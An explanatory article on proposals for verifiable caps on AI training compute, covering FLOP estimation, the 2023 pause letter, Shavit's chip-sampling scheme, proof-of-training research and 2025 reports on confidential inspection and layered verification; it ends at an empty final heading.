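# Verifiable limits on training transformative AI: the proposals and how governments have responded

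## What a verifiable limit on AI training means

A verifiable limit on AI training is a cap on the computation a developer may use to train an AI model, with checks that let outsiders confirm compliance. Researchers, AI companies and some legislators have proposed such limits since 2023. Most of them worry about transformative AI, which could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, or about superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability across most tasks. Their proposals range from a voluntary six-month pause to a treaty with inspectors. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a cap on training that other states can verify.

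### How developers train a frontier model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern called the architecture. It takes in text and guesses the next word. The parameters start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. In training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares each guess with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guess. Developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens in a long stage called pre-training. A further stage, post-training, trains the model to follow instructions and handle particular jobs such as coding.

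Few companies publish the size of their training runs, but Meta did for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest version has 405 billion parameters and that Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a run's training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses.

That total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. A single chip would need roughly 3,800 years to train Llama 3 at that pace, which is why developers use warehouses full of them.

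### The arithmetic

There are two ways to work out a run's training compute, and they start from different facts. If the design of the model is known, a rule of thumb is usually enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, derives the factor of six from the training loop. Producing a guess takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working back through the network to find the adjustments takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

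The rule ignores some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this matters little in practice. For Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues compared the rule's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a fuller calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

The word "parameters" can be even more misleading. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so their training compute depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has the same headline size as the example above and was trained on more text, but it used less than a twentieth of the compute. A limit on total parameters would not distinguish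 between the two.

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = number of chips × top speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that chips actually achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (about that of Nvidia's H100), run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. They would perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the figure from the design side.

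An outsider would not know the 40%, though. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, and across that range the same chips running for the same 90 days could perform between 1.6 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations. The number format adds more uncertainty, because chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the customary 16-bit ones. An outsider can therefore tell a huge run from a small one, but not a run just under a cap from one just over it, so any cap that relies on outside estimates needs a wide margin.

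Proposals also differ on which compute counts toward the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers of the largest models to count nearly all the compute that contributes to the finished model, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples they discard. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pre-training, because later tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. But Erben and colleagues (2025) described large-scale post-training as an emerging practice, and a cap on pre-training alone would encourage developers to stop just below it and call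 any further training post-training.

### Why compute became the thing to limit

The case for limiting compute rests partly on the difficulty of tracking the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the technical ingredients as data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are out, anyone can copy them and no inspector can count the copies. A chip is a physical object that sits in one place, and while one developer is using it, another cannot.

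AI chips are also hard to hide in the quantities that matter. An eight-chip H100 system draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the figure Sastry and colleagues use, so the 10,000 chips in the example would draw nearly 13 megawatts, not counting cooling. Big AI data centres cover the area of several football fields and can cost billions of dollars, and their owners must apply for permits and grid connections. Chip production is also highly concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations.

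Limits on compute matter because a model's capabilities depend partly on the compute used to train it. Researchers have found that performance improves in a fairly regular way as developers add compute, a pattern known as scaling laws, although the link has weakened as developers find other ways to improve capability. Companies have responded by using more compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 on, much faster than chips became cheaper, so the growth came mostly from buying more chips. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an International AI Safety Report estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

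Satellites can show a building but not the work going on inside it, and the chips that train a model can also serve its users. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI compute goes to running finished models, so busy chips are not evidence of a breach. Owners could also put a data centre underground or inside a factory. Companies with nothing to hide build giant sites today because concentrating chips is cheaper, but a government that wanted to cheat could accept the extra cost and spread a training run across many small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore prefer tracking chips from the factories that make them to searching for secret data centres afterwards. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced types.

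### Report, license, cap, ban

Proposals to "limit" training differ widely in what they require. Under a reporting rule, a developer must tell an authority about a large run and may then go ahead. The compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, for instance, starts with a duty to notify. Under a licensing rule, the developer needs permission first. The UN board outlines a system in which companies that rent out computing power would check that a developer had registered a run before granting access. A cap sets an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed. A ban forbids a kind of system, such as superintelligence, regardless of the resources used to make it. A pause is a cap or a ban with an end date.

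The stricter the rule, the more a verifier has to prove. A developer that forgets to report a training run can file late with little harm. But a run that exceeds a cap produces a finished model, which is a computer file the owner can copy and hide. The verifier of a cap therefore has to show that nobody anywhere has done such a run, and preferably detect one before it ends. A ban is even harder to verify because it depends on what a system can do, which cannot be determined from chip counts alone.

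Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They would base most decisions about safeguards on tests of the models themselves, though they allow precautionary measures tied to compute if regulators can lift them later. A hard cap would use compute alone to decide whether a model may be trained, so anyone who proposes one has to explain why such a rough measure should be enough.

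### What a verifier has to find out

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as a fine or sanctions. Scher and Thiergart deliberately leave enforcement out of their report, which is useful because inspectors might detect a breach and governments still do nothing. The distinction is less clear for some proposed hardware. A chip that cannot exchange data with other chips fast enough to join a large training run would prevent a breach as well as provide evidence about compliance.

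Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of their work reduces the verifier's task to finding out where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do.

Locating chips is the most familiar task, and it requires consent more than new technology. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips, and install cameras, much as they have done under nuclear arms treaties.

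Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping in which the owner accounts for the chips' hours and shows that too few remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Even accounting for nearly all the hours may not be enough if a country has many chips. The example run of 10,000 chips for 90 days used 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose a country declares a million such chips and inspectors can account for 99% of their time over a year. The remaining 1% is nearly 88 million chip-hours, enough for four runs of that size if the owner could pool them.

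Answering the last question, what a finished model can do, requires testing the model. The inspectors must be sure that they have the real model and not a weaker stand-in, and the owner must be sure that the inspectors will not steal it. MIRI concedes that, even then, evaluators are falling behind the systems they evaluate. This is a large part of why so many proposals rely on compute instead.

How hard these jobs are depends on who is checking whom. Outsiders have to take a company's promise about its own conduct on trust. National inspection is much stronger, because a regulator can legally demand a developer's records and compare the two estimates of training compute. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates may differ by a factor of two, and that a more than tenfold gap would be evidence of a breach. But both estimates come from the developer, which could carefully falsify them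 so that they agree. Records from the cloud company that rented out the chips would help, unless the developer and the cloud company are the same firm. Those records may also be held abroad. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, for example, and a European regulator would need another government's cooperation to inspect their records.

Rival states have no court that both obey, and the state under inspection may itself be organising the fraud. Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China checking each other, when each has billions of dollars to spend on cheating and engineers with physical access to the chips. They want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long, though they think weaker checks are still worth combining. Each side would also suspect the other of planting a back door in the monitoring equipment or using inspections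 to spy. Scher and Thiergart consider verification feasible if leaders want it badly enough, but acknowledge that most of the methods they describe need years of development. The experts consulted by the UN board disagreed about whether hardware checks between states are possible at all, with some estimating two years and tens of millions of dollars and others saying it could not be done.

### The 2023 pause letter

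The demand for a limit that others could check reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

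The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors." If the labs did not agree to one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, while work on existing systems could continue. The signatories also asked for new authorities to track large pools of computing power.

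The open letter calling for a six-month pause did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, or what "more powerful" meant. Kahn pointed out both gaps within days in a Fortune report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) partly addressed the second gap. It called total training compute a good proxy for power and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but gave no figure. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and said there was no realistic way to carry it out unless governments enforced it. The signatories had also named governments as the fallback, so they and Ng were not far apart on enforcement.

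No pause followed. By the time the six months ended, the institute had turned to measures that only a state could impose. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) recommended compulsory registration of large concentrations of computing power and licences for deploying powerful systems. Writing for the institute on the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre said in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. No lab agreed to stop, so nobody had to find out whether a pause could be verified. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

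## Sampling chips for records of past training: Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal

In March 2023, Shavit, then at Harvard University, published a detailed scheme for checking compliance with limits on training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) AI chips would keep small records of their work, and inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips for traces of training, much as auditors examine a sample of a company's invoices.

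Shavit assumed an owner that wants to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. A good chance of getting caught should deter such an owner, so inspectors do not have to make cheating impossible.

### Fingerprints on the chip

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a slice of the model's weights (parameters) and updates that slice at every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pause the work at random moments and copy the slice into the owner's storage. In his main example this happens about once every ten days. The firmware would also compute a hash of the slice and either store it where the owner cannot change it or send it to a server that the verifier trusts.

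A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit of the file changes the hash. In practice, nobody can work out the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash. An inspector therefore learns nothing about the model from the hash, but can later ask for the slice and use the hash to confirm that the chip held it that day.

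### The owner's record

Because the slice alone does not reveal how the owner trained the model, Shavit would require the owner to keep a "training transcript" for every run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The owner gives the verifier hashes of the transcript's contents and keeps the contents themselves private.

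The owner must name the declared run that produced each fingerprint inspectors find. This includes small runs, because an inspector cannot tell from one slice how big the run was. If the owner cannot account for a fingerprint, the verifier has grounds to suspect an undeclared run.

An owner might also submit a false record, so the verifier recomputes parts of it. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the data listed in the record, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Shavit took this method from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed it as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves.

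The verifier can test the whole record by recomputing a few stretches because the owner must submit the hashes before learning which stretches the verifier will choose. Each stretch must also start from exactly the weights on which the previous one ended. An invented history will contain breaks, where the listed data do not lead from one checkpoint to the next. If a tenth of the stretches are false, 30 random checks will catch at least one of them about 96% of the time. A random sample would probably miss a single false stretch among thousands, so Shavit suggests that the owner also disclose how far the weights moved in each stretch, to help the verifier choose where to look.

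The owner would not want to show its data and weights to a rival government. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The owner loads the real files onto the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes and reruns the chosen stretches of training. The verifier receives only a pass or a fail.

Shavit defined what a forgery-proof version of this would have to achieve, but left finding one to later research. Other researchers had already defeated the 2021 method, and his problem is harder because the forger has carried out the real run and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than the run cost.

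### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a share f of all chips holds evidence of such a run. A randomly chosen chip then has a 1 − f chance of holding none, and the chance that s chips in a row all hold none is (1 − f)^s. So the chance of finding the run is

1 − (1 − f)^s

With f = 1% and s = 300, this is about 95%. The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, so 300 inspections work as well for a million chips as for a hundred thousand, provided that 1% of them hold evidence.

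For a run of a given size, though, f shrinks as the stock of chips grows. Take a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, Shavit's projection for a model with 280 billion parameters. At full speed, 314 H100 chips could complete it in a year. In a stock of 100,000 chips, that is 0.314%. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will store at least one in a 30-day inspection period, so f is about 0.298%. Turning the formula round gives the number of inspections needed for a chance p of detection:

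s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − f)

For p = 90%, the answer is 771 chips a year. Shavit gives these figures for other runs, all for a 90% chance of detection:

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
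| 280 billion parameters (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion parameters (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | too few chips for the run | 58 |

Inspectors could enforce a limit near the size of today's largest training runs by sampling relatively few chips. If the limit were low enough to catch another GPT-3, a model from 2020, they would have to inspect about a quarter of the world's chips every year.

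Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, which would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. More chips or faster chips would require more inspectors.

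Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from before a run crossed the limit doesn't prove that it went on to do so. Under his timetable, inspectors find a run within 30 days of its end, when the owner already has the finished model. A verifier who wants to step in earlier can look for smaller runs and inspect continuously, but that takes more inspections. An owner who stretches a run over a longer period can use fewer chips, but inspectors get more rounds, and Shavit calculates that the chance of detection drops by less than 5%.

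### Recomputation since 2023

Most of the later research on Shavit's open problems concerns recomputation. A few months after his paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) used the fact that a model briefly does better on data it has just seen. A verifier can check whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data listed in the record. The paper's tests caught every attack then known against proof of learning. Later experiments in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) showed that the tests are less effective at detecting undeclared extra data.

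Rounding was a more basic obstacle. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and these differences build up over a long training run. Shavit expected that a verifier would have to accept near matches, which leaves some room for a false record. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the differences across three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

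Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went much further in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get the same result, down to the last bit. Training cost about five times as much as with optimised software. By the usual rule of thumb, the run used roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 took. Exact repetition has worked on larger models in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact matches for all 2,100 steps tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

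Liu and Sharma came closest to Shavit's combination of fingerprints and partial recomputation. Their software takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats about 1% of the steps. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, it caught nearly all data tampering large enough to matter, and in the largest tests it slowed training by at most 19%. Shavit expected owners to accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than 20%, so the overhead still needs to fall. The system also runs on the trainer's own machines and relies on the assumption that the trainer can't forge its protected program. It may be secure enough for a scientific leaderboard, but a state could put far more effort into breaking it.

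Shavit suggested using the same kind of fingerprint to check inference, the running of a finished model, which is easier to repeat than training. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that standard software usually gives exactly repeatable results if the owner records a few facts, such as the chip type and how many requests the chip handled together. Cankaya uses the same sampling formula as above, so if 0.1% of an owner's records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding a false one. The experiments did not cover training, where some common software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though developers can choose alternatives that do not.

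All these methods need someone to repeat the computation, and rival states would need a cluster they all trust to do it. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for it by showing mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything else about the computation. Shavit rejected these proofs as far too slow for large models, and the speed of existing systems supports his judgment. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), fine-tuning is the natural place to start using them, because it can leave most of the model unchanged.

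Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, disagree with Shavit about the future of zero-knowledge proofs of training. They cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training about 500,000 times, and argue that proving only randomly chosen steps would cut the developer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%. They think a working demonstration would take about three years. These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, and the design does not yet cover mixtures of experts or training spread over several data centres.

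### Assumptions about chips and runs

Shavit's sampling works only if the chips' records can be trusted. The chips must run only firmware with an approved signature, and their owner must not be able to alter the stored hashes. Shavit conceded that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, so inspectors would also look for signs of tampering. Many chips already in use in 2023 lacked the necessary features, and he doubted that governments could upgrade or even find them all.

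Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* drops the assumption that chips can be trusted. It keeps Shavit's hashed records and random samples but would collect the evidence with separate, guarded devices on the data centre's network cables. This would work with existing chips, but the site would need continuous physical monitoring. Cankaya also doubts that a total FLOP count is enough to expose secret development, and wants evidence about each job.

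The scheme also depends on a complete register of chips. Governments would record each chip at the factory and track it to its final owner, and inspectors would confirm during their visits that the owner still had it. Better proofs of training cannot make up for gaps in the register, because they can establish only what a sampled chip did, and inspectors sample only listed chips.

Even for listed chips, Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He therefore expected to exempt some chips at first, and his guarantee covers only the rest. Newer research has made progress on this. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter outside the chips exposed, within a day, most training runs hidden among declared inference. The best concealment method the researchers found escaped detection about one time in seven and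 nearly doubled the compute needed. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property that inference has and frontier training lacks, so developers would not have to reveal confidential information.

Finally, Shavit assumed that the most dangerous models would keep coming from very large runs on specialised chips. Splitting a run between data centres does not defeat his method, because inspectors sample individual chips. But better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, and the number of inspections grows quickly as runs get smaller, as the table shows.

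One of Shavit's safeguards was to have the owner commit to the training data before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the data do not exist beforehand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the method of Choi and colleagues has the same limitation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning out of their design, although they consider it increasingly important to the best models' abilities.

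## Inspecting data centres without exposing their secrets: two 2025 reports

An inspector who can see enough of a data centre's work to rule out a forbidden training run can probably also see things the owner has good reason to hide. A developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights and training methods, which a thief could copy. If the owner is an army or an intelligence agency, the chips may be working on military plans. An early attempt to solve this problem was Shavit's trusted cluster, which would rerun parts of a training run and release only a pass or a fail. Two long reports from July 2025 examined how rival governments could carry out inspections in practice without exposing such secrets.

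Harack, Trager and colleagues describe one system in detail in *Verification for International AI Governance*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, examines how several kinds of evidence could support each other.

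### Secrecy as an engineering problem

An inspection threatens a data centre owner's secrets only to the extent that it reveals more than whether the owner has complied. In the ideal version, which Harack and colleagues call "verifiable confidential computing", nobody else can tell what the owner computed, but the owner can prove it exactly and completely, when and where it chooses. No existing system does this, and their report is about how close engineers could get.

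The verifier also has secrets to protect, because it may want to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a developer who saw the tests in advance could train the model to pass them. So each side has to supply data without showing it to the other.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly make a given amount of compute more dangerous. They also assume that armies and spy agencies use AI for sensitive work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. They argue that satellites and espionage cannot replace cooperation, because neither can reliably reveal the details of what a rival's chips compute.

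### Two data centres

Under the scheme, engineers install extra hardware in the owner's data centre solely to record what the AI chips do. These records then go to a smaller data centre, ideally in a neutral country, that both sides build, inspect and guard together.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to collect the evidence. One relies on confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that lets two parties run agreed software on private data and see only the result. The other puts the recording hardware outside the AI chips, in the network equipment. A leading AI chip is so complicated that nobody can check its whole structure after manufacture without destroying it. A device that only copies traffic and computes hashes can be much simpler, so an older factory can make it and engineers from both countries can examine it.

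In the neutral data centre, nothing should get in or out unless both sides agree. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or even destroy every memory device in the building if it feared a raid. The host country could always seize the site by force, so its location might become a key part of the negotiations.

### Following one claim from the chips to the verdict

Suppose an owner declares that a cluster spent the year answering users' requests and did no large training run. Under the network version of the scheme, the check would go roughly like this.

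Engineers from both sides first inspect the cluster, comparing its chips and cables with the declared plan and looking for any other way to send data out, such as a hidden radio. Then they seal the equipment and install cameras and other sensors that would reveal tampering. Inspectors return when the owner replaces hardware, and sometimes at random.

The recording devices sit at the cluster's connection to the outside world and at the entrance to each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. As data pass through, a device saves a full copy for the owner and sends the verifier only a hash. The verifier can use the hashes collected over the year to detect whether the owner has altered the saved data.

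The owner then takes the encrypted records to the neutral data centre. Computers there hash them again and compare the results with the verifier's list. If the owner has left something out, a hash on the list will have no matching data.

Once the records match, the verifier's software can examine the real data. It can check whether the traffic fits the declared jobs, rerun a random sample of requests on the declared model to see whether it gives the same answers, and compare the computation those jobs needed with what the chips could have done in the time. Both sides see the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the owner's files.

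As with the chip-hour bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart describe, the verdict comes with a margin, because some computing time will remain unexplained.

Pod size affects that margin. The devices record what enters and leaves a pod, but not the traffic between the chips inside, which would be impractical to record in full. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100 chips at full speed could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, and a large pod might hold that many. A cap near that level would therefore need small pods or extra checks inside them. Harack and colleagues leave open how large a pod could be before the scheme stops working. They also warn that an owner could hide data in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where a reader would expect noise, and conclude that recording traffic at the boundary is not enough by itself.

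Like Shavit's inspections, this check may come too late to stop a run. The two sides could instead lock the chips until the neutral data centre has approved a training plan. They could also test the model during training, but then the verifier's secret tests might have to run on the owner's machines, where the owner could more easily steal them. Owners may want the check to be delayed, since old records are less useful to a spy.

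Automated tests will sometimes give an unclear answer, and a human expert might then have to look at the data. Harack and colleagues suggest that the expert could work inside the neutral site and send out only a yes or no for each question. Because a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, an expert who saw the most sensitive material might have to live in isolation for years. The researchers think this would be unworkable in most cases, but keep it as a last resort for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement.

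The two sides could instead restrict how chips are connected, a cruder option that needs far less secret information. Very large training runs would become slow and expensive, and inspectors would only have to check the wiring. Harack and colleagues think this could discourage large runs but probably not ban them, and it would also get in the way of permitted work.

### Weapons, mobile devices and other hard cases

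Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They rated the prospects of verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and "limited" after the same five years.

Inspecting a weapon reveals too much about it. An inspector who opens a drone to confirm that its AI cannot fire without a human also learns how to defeat the drone. Even if the inspection succeeds, its findings may not hold for long, because the owner can load different software the next day. Other mobile devices in sensitive use have the same problem. An army could keep sealed logs of what each weapon did and have a neutral computer check them after a war. But somebody would have to turn the laws of war into software tests, and the other side would have to believe that the logs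 were complete.

Military data centres pose a milder version of the difficulty, since an army will not want a rival to know where its chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest building small data centres inside shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, and the owner would then move it to a secret place while its sensors kept reporting. They call the idea highly speculative and describe a possible attack on it. A verifier could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out where the containers are from when each one's sensors registered it.

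Two other gaps matter more for a limit on training. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that nobody could fully police it once copies of a model have spread. The scheme also cannot by itself verify AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, because data can enter and leave through those tools. Harack and colleagues say this second problem may have no solution.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues assume that any single method might fail. They interviewed 18 experts and reviewed more than 20 methods, looking only at large-scale work, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They divide the verifier's job into four tasks:

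- confirm that the declared work really took place as described
- test whether that work obeyed the rules
- make sure that known data centres did no other large-scale work
- make sure that there are no hidden clusters

Each of the six "layers" is a family of similar methods that could cover all four tasks on its own. Three layers rely on equipment and three on people.

**Security features in AI chips** would sign records of the code, data and models the chips used, which would directly expose a false declaration. No other layer gives such a precise view. But one side may distrust the companies that make the chips, and engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made.

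**Network taps** are separate devices that would copy a random sample of the data that chips, servers or racks send each other. If the owner says a cluster is answering users but its chips are exchanging the data of a training run, the traffic won't match the claim. Taps between racks would miss much of this traffic. Taps on every link between chips would capture it, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced equipment to fit them. The owner would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

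**Physical sensors** would record the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Hidden work might make the declared job take longer than it should, make the chips draw more power than that job needs, or produce the wrong pattern of readings. Sensors cannot identify which model is running, so the verifier would also rerun parts of the declared work on chips it trusts. A violation small enough to fall within the measurements' margins of error could go undetected.

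**Whistleblowers.** Employees would see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared and could say whether it was false. They would regularly meet the verifier in person, so that the employer could not simply keep them away. Anonymity and cash rewards would encourage them to speak. This layer could expose any violation that staff know about, including a secret site.

**Interviews.** Verifiers would question employees who do not intend to reveal anything, looking for contradictions between their accounts. To protect other secrets, both sides would agree on a narrow list of topics beforehand. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

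**National intelligence.** Spies, intercepted messages and hacking can uncover violations without the suspect's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from intelligence supplied by its member states. But other countries may find it hard to judge such evidence and may not trust the intelligence agency that supplies it.

The three human layers work because training a leading model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed, which would make secrets easier to keep.

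Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about people as a source of evidence. They assume that whistleblowing can help in open fields such as academic research, but not in armies or secret state projects. A government can keep forbidden work away from anyone allowed to report it, choose loyal staff, and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues, however, consider the human layers the only ones that could start with little preparation. If Harack and colleagues are right, the checks that are ready first are weakest against military and secret state projects, the cheating that rivals fear most.

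### What happens when checks fail together

Several layers of checks can catch violations that a single layer would miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier has three checks, each with a 60% chance of catching a given violation. If the checks fail independently, a violation escapes all three 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so the verifier catches 93.6% of violations.

Now suppose the checks share a weakness, such as equipment the cheater has secretly compromised, and this weakness defeats all three in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, they work independently and each succeeds 80% of the time. Each check alone still catches 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of violations, but together they catch only 0.75 × (1 − 0.2³) = 74.4%.

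| How the three checks fail (illustrative figures) | Chance that at least one catches the violation |
|---|---|
| Independently | 93.6% |
| All at once in a quarter of cases, otherwise independently | 74.4% |
| Always together | 60% |

In the middle case, extra checks with the same weakness would hardly help, and even a hundred of them could not raise the total above 75%. A verifier gains more from a mediocre check that fails for different reasons than from another good check with the same weakness.

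Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but some share weaknesses. A small, carefully chosen team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. The taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so an attack on those computers could disable both. A training run spread over thousands of consumer devices would escape all three technical layers, which monitor only AI chips, but it would probably involve many accomplices, giving the human layers more chances to detect it.

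The best argument for using both people and machines to check compliance is that fooling the machines takes people who could reveal it. A state that wants to defeat the chips' security features needs engineers to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the hardware, or someone at the factory to swap the design. Baker and colleagues also list 15 weaker methods, such as financial audits and satellite images, that can force a cheater to involve more people. For example, an owner who builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites has to hire one of the few companies that know how, and its employees become potential witnesses.

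Baker and colleagues judge any plan by whichever of the four tasks it performs worst, because adding checks to one task does not protect the others. Suppose the three independent checks cover known data centres, but the verifier has only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster. A sensible cheater will build the hidden cluster, and the whole system will then have only a 20% chance of catching that cheater.

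### Cost, time and readiness

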